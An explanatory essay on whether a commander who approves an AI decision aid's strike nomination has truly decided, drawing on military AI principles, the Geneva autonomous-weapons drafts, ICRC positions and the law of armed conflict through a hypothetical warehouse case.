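# Whether Commanders Must Understand AI Reasoning for Their Approval to Count as a Decision

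## What it means for a commander to decide on a machine's recommendation

A military decision aid is a computer system that gives a commander an assessment, a forecast, a target nomination or a plan, and leaves the approval to a human. Early decision aids, from the 1970s, used hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn from data, and armed forces now use them to help choose what to strike. In the war on Iran the US military hit more than 13,000 targets, and according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) it used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages. Part of their appeal is that they reduce the number of people needed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a system called Maven, needed twenty people to match a targeting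 cell that had over two thousand support staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

Militaries still expect a human to exercise judgement over a machine's recommendations, although Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision aids. People disagree about what that human must understand for the approval to be a decision and not a formality, and about whether good grounds for trusting the machine can replace understanding it.

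In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander has ten minutes to approve or reject a strike. Her decision aid has ranked six possible strikes. The first is on a warehouse at the edge of a town, which the aid labels a munitions store with a score of 0.91. The screen also shows a recommended weapon, a low estimate of civilian harm, a short paragraph of reasons, and a forecast that the stock will soon leave by lorry, which is why she has only ten minutes. The aid based its label on drone footage of lorries arriving after dark, three intercepted radio calls and a warm roof, but she may not see any of this evidence. Nobody in the headquarters has been inside the building. It may be a munitions store, or it may be a flour depot for a bakery, since bakeries also load at night.

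### What the commander can see of the aid's working

Her screen probably combines several kinds of software, and they differ in how much of their working she could follow even with unlimited time.

The estimate of civilian harm may come from rule-based software, in which engineers write the rules by hand and the same input always gives the same output. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a tool that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A user can check that calculation with pencil and paper. But rules cover only what someone thought to write down, so a traditional tool for estimating collateral damage may not account for civilians driving past the target. Rule-based aids of the 1980s also became unmaintainable once they held too many rules. Nobody in a headquarters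 will read through a system with thousands of rules, even if it is readable in principle.

The label "munitions store" comes from a classifier, a program that sorts images or signals into categories. Developers don't write its rules. They train it on labelled examples, adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the program's labels mostly match theirs. The program then labels new objects by how closely they resemble those examples. The user sees the label, the score and perhaps a box drawn round the object. The score of 0.91 is a probability only if someone has checked that about 91 in 100 objects with that score are what the label says. Some classifiers score people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, which combines calling patterns, social media connections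 and frequent changes of residence into one risk score per person. An officer who has only the score cannot tell which of these factors contributed most to it.

The paragraph of reasons may come from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. The user sees fluent sentences and can often ask for more. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir, a US software company, advertises a data platform whose users can ask questions in plain English and get clarification of its outputs. But the model's internal workings are no easier to inspect than a classifier's, and the stated reasons are themselves output, which may not match whatever produced the ranking. Developers also apply these models to planning. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system for generating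 courses of action.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) worry in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that an operator who chats with an AI system will come to think of it as something like a human companion, and will be likely to use it for tasks it hasn't been tested on. Some early demonstrations presented something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate plans and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle.

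Decision aids also differ in purpose. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish description, prediction and prescription, and add that many systems do more than one. The commander's system does all three, since the label describes, the forecast about the lorries predicts, and the ranking prescribes. The ICRC report warns of a danger in this merging. Several people once took these steps separately, each with some room for judgement. Now one system delivers the combined result, and the only judgement left to the human may be whether to trust the system.

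### Approving, deciding and ratifying

Approval is the commander's outward act of saying yes, after which the strike goes ahead. A decision is an answer, yes or no, that her own judgement helps determine. Ratification is approval to which she adds no judgement of her own. If a log records only her yes, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether she decided or ratified.

A commander can agree with the machine and still make a decision rather than merely ratify its recommendation. If she looks at the footage, asks her intelligence officer whether the town has a bakery, and then approves, she has decided, even if this takes only forty seconds. A rough test is whether anything she could have noticed at the time would have led her to say no. The test doesn't settle whether that has to be a fact about the warehouse or a fact about the machine.

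The ICRC report also seems to deny the distinction. It says that a decision is a human act, and that even if the human does exactly what the system proposes, "it is still a decision". This is hard to fault as a statement about who acted, and it blocks the excuse that the computer chose. Yet the same passage calls for humans to be able to decide rightly when the output is wrong, and the ICRC's own observations on the report warn against the human "rubber stamp", so the ICRC still draws the distinction in different terms. Zhou and Greipl, writing for the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2024, describe rubber-stamping in practice as launching an attack based on an output without actually assessing whether the attack is lawful. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that having a human in the process does not by itself rule this out.

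The difference matters for responsibility, of which *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. Accountability concerns whom to blame or punish, and it normally presupposes that the person knew what she was doing and had control over it. Answerability is the ability to explain and justify the choice to others. Attributability concerns whose choice it was, meaning whose values it expresses.

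Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who follows a software ranking of job applicants without understanding how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a commitment to diversity. The ranking presupposes value-judgements she has never endorsed, and to that extent the choice of candidate is less hers, even if it contains no error. This holds even if she happens to share those values, because she had no insight into them. The commander's list also rests on value-judgements. A person or a training process fixed how much military value offsets how much risk to the people living nearby, and the warehouse may have come first because of that trade-off. If the commander approves the list, she has not weighed lives against military advantage herself, though she may still deserve blame, since Zeiser allows that a person who cannot explain a decision can be at fault for negligence.

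The other reason is that human approval is supposed to catch errors, and the act of approving does little to catch them by itself. Suppose the aid has made 200 nominations in this campaign, of which 184 proved right and 16 wrong. Error detection is the share of wrong outputs that a user rejects or corrects, so a commander who approves all 200 has an error detection of zero. If she rejects one in ten at random, she turns down 20 nominations, of which on average 1.6 are wrong and 18.4 are right. Her rejections help only if they fall on wrong nominations more often than random rejections would. For that she needs information that tends to differ between the good nominations and the bad ones.

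### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automation, may keep a commander from using such information even when she has it. Kahn and colleagues describe a user who monitors the system and the task less closely than the system's accuracy or the task's importance warrants, and who may favour a recommendation even against contradictory evidence. The bias leads to errors of commission, as when the commander strikes the flour depot because the aid nominated it, and to errors of omission, as when she leaves a real rocket battery alone because the aid raised no alert.

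This bias makes overreliance, meaning the acceptance of a wrong output, more likely. Overreliance can also happen without the bias, since a careful officer may check everything available and still be fooled. So can ratification, because a procedure can require operators to carry out recommendations without thinking about them.

More accurate software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Total mistakes may still fall because a more accurate aid makes fewer errors, but users are less watchful for those that remain. Zhou and Greipl say time pressure makes the problem worse because it leaves users little chance to cross-check or challenge an output.

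The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. A commander who rejected every nomination would catch every error but get no benefit from the aid.

### Five levels of understanding

What the commander knows about the nomination can reach any of five levels.

1. The output alone. She knows that the warehouse is first of six, that its label is "munitions store" and that the score is 0.91.
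2. The track record, meaning the observed history of the system's correct and incorrect outputs. She knows about the 184 out of 200. Such a record depends on somebody finding out afterwards what was in the buildings and writing it down. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, urges units to document system flaws and user mistakes in the way the services already report mishaps.
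3. The reliability envelope, meaning the conditions under which the system has been shown to perform well, with its error rates inside and outside them. Suppose 160 of the 200 nominations lay in open country, and 156 of those were right, while 40 lay in or near towns, and only 28 of those were right. The overall 92% then splits into 97.5% and 70%, and tonight's warehouse stands on the edge of a town. Probasco and colleagues give a real instance of the problem: a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily perform well on Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.
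4. The evidence used in this case: the lorries, the radio calls, the warm roof. With these in front of her, an officer who knows the town can raise the matter of the bakery.
5. The mechanism that turned the evidence into the output. She might learn, for instance, that the lorries supplied nearly all of the score and the radio calls almost none, so that if the lorries have an innocent explanation there is very little left.

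The track record and the reliability envelope describe the aid over many cases. The evidence and the mechanism concern tonight's warehouse, and a commander draws on them to understand why the system gave this output in this case. This is case-level understanding, and how much of the mechanism it requires is debatable. People don't always gain these levels of understanding in order. A vendor's engineer, for example, may know the mechanism well and have never seen the record from the field. Secrecy, contracts and the complexity of a model can each keep a commander from the evidence or the mechanism. Official guidance such as *The UK's AI Principles* also allows the required understanding to vary with a person's role.

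Understanding a recommendation is different from receiving an explanation of it. An explanation is something the system produces, such as a list of factors, a highlighted patch of an image or a paragraph of prose. A commander who understands the nomination can tell roughly what would have changed it, for example that the warehouse would not have been listed if the same lorries had been there at noon. She can receive a complete explanation with four minutes to go and understand nothing, while an officer who has worked with the aid for a year may have a fair sense of when it goes wrong without having seen an explanation. The usual vocabulary obscures this difference. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of transparency, and a system can do well on some of them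 even when its user does not understand its recommendations.

### The two claims

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, says that a military AI system should do what its users expect and should do so for reasons people can understand. A system can meet one of these demands and fail the other. Two rival claims about the commander's approval correspond roughly to the two demands.

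One view is that commanders decide only when they understand the reasons for the particular recommendation. On this view, a commander who cannot say why the aid picked a certain warehouse has no independent basis for questioning the choice, so she merely ratifies it, however good the aid may be. The ICRC comes close to this view in calling for users who can understand and challenge a system's outputs. Zeiser also wants transparency, but mainly about the values built into the aid, which a commander could know without knowing how it works.

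The rival claim is that warranted reliance is enough for a commander's approval to count as a decision. On this view, a commander who defers to an aid, accepting its output because of its source without assessing the reasons for it, can still be exercising judgement, provided she has good grounds for thinking the aid reliable in the conditions at hand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) defends a related position: an expert can exercise judgement about the opaque system itself, and can understand it intuitively even if it is not transparent. The paper holds that she must still judge whether to attack, because a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants whom the law allows her to attack and still miss morally important reasons not to attack them.

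For the warehouse on the edge of the town, the two claims lead to much the same conclusion. An aid that has been wrong in 12 of 40 such cases hardly warrants reliance, so the commander should look at the evidence or reject the strike. The claims lead to different conclusions if the warehouse is in open country, where the aid has been right in 156 of 160 cases, and her screen doesn't show the lorries or the radio calls. If warranted reliance is enough, she can accept the label, judge for herself whether the strike is worth making, and approve it, and her approval counts as a decision. If a decision requires case-level understanding, she has only ratified the aid's answer about what is in the building.

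## What military principles, directives and treaty drafts require

Governments and armed forces have published many principles on AI. Most mention understanding, usually calling for "appropriate" understanding by "relevant" personnel. This wording leaves unclear whether a brigade commander is relevant, and whether an appropriate understanding of her decision aid includes why it made a particular recommendation.

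### Appropriate understanding by relevant personnel

The US Department of Defense memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021) reaffirms five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. The principles apply to all of the department's AI, for both combat and office work, so they cover decision aids. The "traceable" principle requires the department to develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of technology, development processes, and operational methods". This requirement includes auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

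The principle doesn't specify who the relevant personnel are, so they could be engineers, testers or lawyers as easily as commanders. It also requires only a general understanding of the technology, how it was built and how to operate it. Suppose a programme office far from the front holds the training data and design file for the commander's aid and can audit both. The department could fairly claim to have met the principle even if the commander sees only a label and a score of 0.91. Even someone who understood everything the principle lists would know only in general how the aid works, and could not tell her what it did with the data on tonight's lorries and radio calls.

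A separate principle, "reliable", is closer to the reliability envelope. It requires "explicit, well-defined uses" for AI capabilities, and testing within those uses. The department must do the testing, but no particular person has to know the results. The memorandum also includes a plan for what it calls warfighter trust, which consists of training, a testing framework, real-time monitoring and "algorithm confidence metrics". These could give a commander grounds for relying on the aid even if she doesn't know its reasons.

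The principle of "explainability and traceability" in NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 is weaker than its name suggests. It calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through review procedures and checks by NATO or its members, but doesn't specify who must be able to understand them.

The UK defence ministry's principle of "understanding" (2022) goes further in one respect, because it requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand the outputs of AI-enabled systems as well as the systems themselves. Designers must build in the means for them to do so. A nomination is an output, and the officer who approves it is surely a relevant individual, so on a strict reading she must understand the nomination itself. The ministry's commentary supports a looser reading. In it, the ministry concedes that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain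 fully, and accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally responsible. Its examples of what personnel may need to know are mostly about the reliability envelope, such as a system's limitations, the right environment for its use and the ways it can fail. In November 2024 the ministry followed the principles with a directive, JSP 936, which applies them throughout a system's life.

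The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, is the clearest about who must understand. It says states should train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to sufficiently understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make sound judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This covers the commander, since she uses the aid whenever she acts on its ranking. But understanding the aid's capabilities and limitations again means knowing where it is reliable. She would meet this standard by knowing that the aid does badly near towns, even if nobody had shown her the drone footage.

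US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training so that both understand how a system's autonomy works and what its limits are. But the directive doesn't apply to decision aids.

None of these texts clearly requires a commander to have case-level understanding, and only the UK principle can be read that way. The word "appropriate" is reasonable in that a mechanic who receives a maintenance forecast and a commander who receives a strike nomination need different things, and one fixed standard would suit neither. But the texts mostly let the armed forces decide what is appropriate. A force that gave its commanders a label, a score and a half-day course on the aid's weaknesses could claim to comply with nearly all of them.

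### The American changes of 2026

In January 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The strategy does not mention the 2020 principles. It orders the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, so the "traceable" principle may formally remain, but its standing is doubtful. A passage headed with the phrase "Responsible AI" instead rules out models with ideological "tuning" and requires contracts to permit "any lawful use". One of the strategy's seven leading projects will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy sets no requirement for what the people using those agents must understand.

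The strategy could also make it harder to get good evidence of an AI system's reliability, which commanders could rely on instead of understanding its reasoning. It states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, and it lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. It also calls for vendors' newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release.

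Frequently replacing models makes a track record hard to interpret. If the commander's aid gets a new model after every fifty nominations, her record of 200 covers four different systems, each with only about ten nominations in or near towns. If the newest one has been right in seven of its ten, she has learned little, because an aid that is right 85% of the time would get seven or fewer right out of ten nearly one time in five. The 30-day rule is aimed at large commercial models, so it might affect the paragraph of reasons on her screen, and perhaps the ranking, more than the classifier that labelled the warehouse.

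The rule may be hard to carry out. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that the services routinely take three to six months, or longer, to authorise software for their networks. He also describes a competing demand from Congress. The defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 requires a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and principles for ethical use. At present, each service's testers decide how much evidence is enough. Air Force certification of a model carries no presumptive weight with the Navy, so "tested" can mean different things to commanders in different services.

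In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and its report appeared in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. According to the report, the doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating each action and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, but the report does not mention what they must know. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

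A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended by late September, so the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard in Directive 3000.09 may already have changed. Later in June, the Pentagon announced AI tools that would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and use the results to generate options for commanders. It said the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously, which makes them decision aids, so a revision limited to weapons would not affect them.

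### The Geneva drafts

Governments have also been trying to write international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. A group of governmental experts has spent three years in Geneva drafting elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so any one delegation can block a phrase.

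The drafts don't cover decision aids. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), dated 18 December, describes a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". An aid that waits for the commander's approval falls outside this description. However, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of talks that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. If so, a targeting system that could fire on its own might be covered even while a commander still approves each strike.

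Another reason for care in applying these drafts to the warehouse case is that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon decides before the weapon has picked its target. She has no nomination to understand and can at best predict how the weapon will behave. With a decision aid, the nomination is on the screen before she approves it, and somebody could in principle explain it to her.

An earlier version of the draft had the strongest language on understanding. It would have required states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch quoted this wording in January 2026 because it was no longer in the draft, and asked for its return. The wording specifies who must receive the explanation, but the explanation is of the weapons' effects, not of their grounds for choosing a target.

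The December draft replaced this with effects that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control, partly through limits on the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. It no longer included traceability or explainability, but it still said that states should ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do, and that states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". These provisions all fit the reliability envelope.

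The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave observers only general reasons for his changes. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, he said his team had streamlined that part of the text to avoid duplication and had limited its changes to topics on which delegations had diverged. Duplication can't be the whole explanation, since nothing else in the December draft requires a weapon to be traceable or explainable. Disagreement is more likely, because the draft opens by describing its contents as wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus", and several governments showed in later debate that they would not accept the two terms.

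The terms were back in the draft by summer. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate and function. In August the chair proposed extending the requirement to the weapons' effects and removing the word "adequate". Delegations then argued over the paragraph at the group's last session, which opened on 31 August. The automatic transcripts, which are not official records, are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

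Pakistan made the fullest case for the four terms. Its delegate argued that a person can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that this judgement means little unless the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. He said that without traceability and explainability, states could not investigate properly or hold individuals accountable after the weapon had operated. Brazil divided the terms in the same way. So two of the strongest supporters of explainability wanted it mainly for investigations after a strike. For the commander's judgement beforehand, they relied on predictability and reliability, which don't require her to know the system's reasons. The ICRC distinguished the terms less sharply and defended all four as helping users to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

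Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms or shown how they would apply in practice. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable", but not with "explainable" and "traceable", which it said have no common interpretation and no clear consequences for weapon design. The United States objected to a duty to understand. Its delegate said "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because the law of armed conflict contains no such norm, and proposed tying understanding to compliance with the existing rules on attack. The US delegation had taken a similar position in March, when it refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). A commander can act in good faith on a system she knows nothing about, so that phrase would require less understanding than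 any of the drafts.

Other governments accepted the terms but wanted to qualify them. Turkey argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and France argued that total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary". Both asked to add "adequately" or a similar word. Australia was more specific at the next meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, saying that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement that keeps its use lawful. This is better than "appropriate" alone, because one can at least ask whether an explanation would have helped a particular commander to judge.

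At the same meeting the UK came closest to demanding case-level understanding. It wanted a weapon's "performance, behaviour and outputs" to be explainable to the people deciding on its development and use. It took "traceable" to mean that the data and decision logic behind an output could be reconstructed, and was willing to drop the term because it was too close to "explainable". If the British wording were applied to a decision aid, someone would have to be able to explain the warehouse nomination to the commander. But the UK proposed it for autonomous weapons, and it would not require the commander to actually receive or understand the explanation.

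The chair's revised draft of 3 September kept the contested concepts and added wording on what they required. Earlier drafts had asked states to ensure that people understood the weapons' capabilities and limitations. The chair said, according to the United Nations transcript, that an understanding is difficult to ensure, and the new draft asked only that they "can be understood", a phrase the US delegation had proposed. The requirement now applies to the weapon rather than the person using it, so a state could meet it with a well-documented weapon even if the commander had never read the documents.

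The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of the session. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of countries as 128. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that, in its view, the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard.

In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that the conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general and the ICRC had wanted. No treaty currently requires anyone to understand an autonomous weapon in the sense these drafts use, and the new process does not cover decision aids.

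### The Red Cross position on decision aids

The ICRC's policy positions do not bind governments. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, a contribution to a UN consultation on military AI, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that do not allow a user to understand, predict and explain how they function and what effects they will have. Among other things, the user must know about the weapon's sensors, the profile it uses to recognise a target, and the risk that it will err or malfunction. In the ICRC's view, an opaque weapon is indiscriminate by nature because nobody controls its effects.

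The submission does not make a similar call to ban opaque decision aids, although it acknowledges that machine learning can make an aid opaque to its user. This is presumably because a human must still act on the output before an attack occurs. The ICRC says that this person must determine for herself whether the attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available, including the aid's output. If she attacks solely on the basis of the output, she is rubber-stamping it, which the ICRC warns against.

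The ICRC's position does not fully match either of the two claims about the commander's approval. The ICRC does not require her to understand the mechanism, so she need not know how much the lorries counted towards the score of 0.91. But a good track record is not enough either, because even in open country, where the aid is nearly always right, a commander who approves on the label alone is a rubber stamp by the ICRC's description. To avoid this, she needs some other information about the building, perhaps from her intelligence officer. How much of that information counts as reasonably available in ten minutes is a question for the law of armed conflict.

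## What the law of armed conflict requires a commander to know

The law of armed conflict has rules on what an attacker must find out about a target, and these rules limit how much of that work a commander can leave to a decision aid. It has no rule on understanding software.

### The duties before an attack

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A munitions store meets this definition, but a bakery's flour depot ordinarily doesn't. Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

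Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, including to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States and Iran had only signed it and Israel had not signed it. Kwik and Van Engers (2021) point out in *Algorithmic fog of war* that much of the law binds these states anyway as custom. Lawyers generally count the duty to verify among the customary rules.

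"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. In ten minutes the commander can't send a scout to the warehouse, but she may be able to watch the footage, redirect a drone or ring her intelligence officer. If the aid's forecast about the stock leaving is wrong, she could have waited until morning. So to argue that further checks were not feasible, she needs some reason to believe the forecast as well as the label.

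The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, which is influential but not binding, accepts that commanders can't personally know every target. But it says they must call for more information if they have even slight doubt, and that evaluating the information must include "a serious check of its accuracy" (quoted in Voss, 2025, *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*). Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, argues that commanders should begin with how an assessment was reached and what else could explain the evidence. Imagery cannot show the inside of a building, and an intercepted call reveals at best what the speaker believes. A bakery could therefore also explain the lorries, the calls and the warm roof, but a commander who sees only the score can't raise these doubts.

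The low estimate of civilian harm does not make up for a doubtful label. If the building holds flour, there is no military advantage to weigh against the harm. If it holds munitions, they may explode, and the low estimate is credible only if the software accounted for an explosion. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, an article on decision aids and proportionality, argues that attackers must take every precaution they can before and during the proportionality assessment.

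### The reasonable commander

Courts judge commanders on what they could know at the time. In autumn 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general retreating through northern Norway, ordered his troops to evacuate the population and destroy the buildings because he believed Soviet forces were close behind. In the Hostage case of 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction may well have been unnecessary in retrospect. It convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because the situation as it appeared to him was enough for him to honestly conclude that military necessity required the destruction. Lawyers call this standard the Rendulic rule.

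In 2003, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. It used a similar test of reasonable belief for whether a target was military. These tests are stricter than a test of honesty alone, which would protect a commander who sincerely believed every output of her AI aid. Voss reports that experts at an international meeting on proportionality did not agree on one standard, but that all their suggestions included "reasonable", "honest" or both.

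Much depends on what information counts as available. If the drone footage is two clicks away, a reasonable commander would probably look at it. If the vendor's software hides it, she can't use it, and a court would have to judge her without it. Opacity can therefore reduce what the law expects of her when she approves, but it does not excuse her force, which chose to buy and field an aid with that screen. A report to the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, cited by Voss, said that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A commander therefore has a weaker excuse if she accepted the screen months earlier, when she could have asked for a better one.

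The information available also includes what she knows about the aid. Its record near towns is poor, so relying on its label alone for this warehouse would be hard to defend. Relying on it in open country would be easier to defend, but the law sets no percentage above which reliance becomes reasonable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces may substitute probabilistic outputs for the qualitative judgements that the law requires.

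Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel in the office of the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on any AI output. A good track record would help show that the reliance was reasonable, although an enemy can undermine that evidence. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (Corn, 2026) describes how forces can use generative AI to fake heat, radar and radio signatures that deceive another side's machines. If the enemy had staged the warm roof and the radio calls to draw fire away from a real store, the aid's record with undeceived sensors would be little evidence of its reliability tonight. Corn leaves open what precautions a force must take to ensure the provenance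 and reliability of its decision aids.

### Whether she must know the aid's reasons

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), West Point professor Scott Sullivan makes a legal case for explanations. He argues that a commander can hardly verify a target if she doesn't know what information led to the nomination and how the system weighed it. He also worries that she may lose control of the proportionality assessment without noticing if the system's output already includes an estimate of the strike's military advantage, which changes with the campaign.

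Sullivan's argument is stronger when applied to the evidence the aid used than to how the aid works. Article 57 requires the commander to verify that the warehouse is a military objective, and she can do that without knowing how the aid works, for instance by having a drone watch what the lorries unload. But she needs to know what evidence the aid used in order to tell whether a second source is independent. Suppose her intelligence officer agrees with the nomination because he has heard the same three radio calls that the aid used. She would think she had two grounds for the strike when she had one. She has less need to know how much weight the aid gave the calls, provided she can weigh them herself. She can also judge the military advantage of the strike herself and ignore the aid's ranking.

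An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes a rule of this kind in the Israeli military, under which a commander evaluating a possible target must start by considering the underlying sensor data, the times of the images and the intercepted communications. The image times could help with the warehouse, because lorries that come at the same hour every night may suggest a bakery. As described, the rule does not require the commander to know how a model combined the evidence.

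Kwik and Van Engers argue that states may be unable to use fully opaque weapons lawfully, because testers can't guarantee how such a weapon will perform in real conditions, commanders can't foresee its effects, and investigators can't find out why it failed. Yet they don't expect a commander to understand the algorithm when lives are at stake. They think she needs a "reasonable understanding" of how the system will work in the situation, which in effect means knowing its reliability envelope. They also think engineers should find the system's weaknesses earlier and pass them on as restrictions on use.

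Their article is about robots that act in the physical world and expressly excludes digital systems that support tactical decisions. The point about foreseeing effects matters less for a decision aid, because the commander can check the target by other means before she approves, even if the aid is fully opaque. The point about investigations applies better. If the strike kills bakery workers, someone needs to find out why the aid selected the depot, or it may repeat the mistake in the next town.

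More explainable models are typically simpler and may predict less well, according to the Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability?* (2024), which summarises work by Kwik and Van Engers. Their paper, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), concludes that the law sets a minimum for both qualities, and that performance should take priority once a system meets both. This makes sense for a weapon that acts on its own output, but a decision aid should be judged by how well it and the commander perform together. Suppose an opaque aid makes 16 wrong nominations in 200 and the commander catches none of them, while a more explainable aid makes 24 in 200 and its explanations help her catch half. The more explainable aid is less accurate, but it leads to 12 wrong strikes instead of 16. If its explanations don't help her catch any errors, it leads to 24, and the opaque aid is better.

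### What a commander may assume about a fielded aid

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether relying on an unexplainable output taints a human decision. He answers that the state must determine whether the systems it acquires are legally acceptable, and that commanders may assume it has done so. A commander can therefore lawfully decide to use an opaque decision aid, within any limits set by the state's legal review or the official concept of use.

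This settles whether she may use the aid, but not whether she may strike the warehouse, because Article 57 applies to each attack and a reviewed aid can still be wrong about a building. Boothby himself questions relying on tests, since a system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later go disastrously wrong by the same logic. The commander's aid might have learned to treat lorries arriving after dark as a sign of munitions, which could work well in many cases but misidentify a bakery that takes deliveries at night.

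Her force may also never have reviewed the aid. Article 36 of the protocol (ICRC edition) requires states to assess the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but a state could argue that software that only advises is none of these. Lawyers also disagree about whether states outside the protocol must conduct formal reviews. Kwik (2026) warns in *Risks to IHL Compliance* that even when a review takes place, abstract legal norms give reviewers too little guidance on complicated systems, so they may overlook important factors. And if the vendor has since replaced the model, the review may describe software that the force no longer uses.

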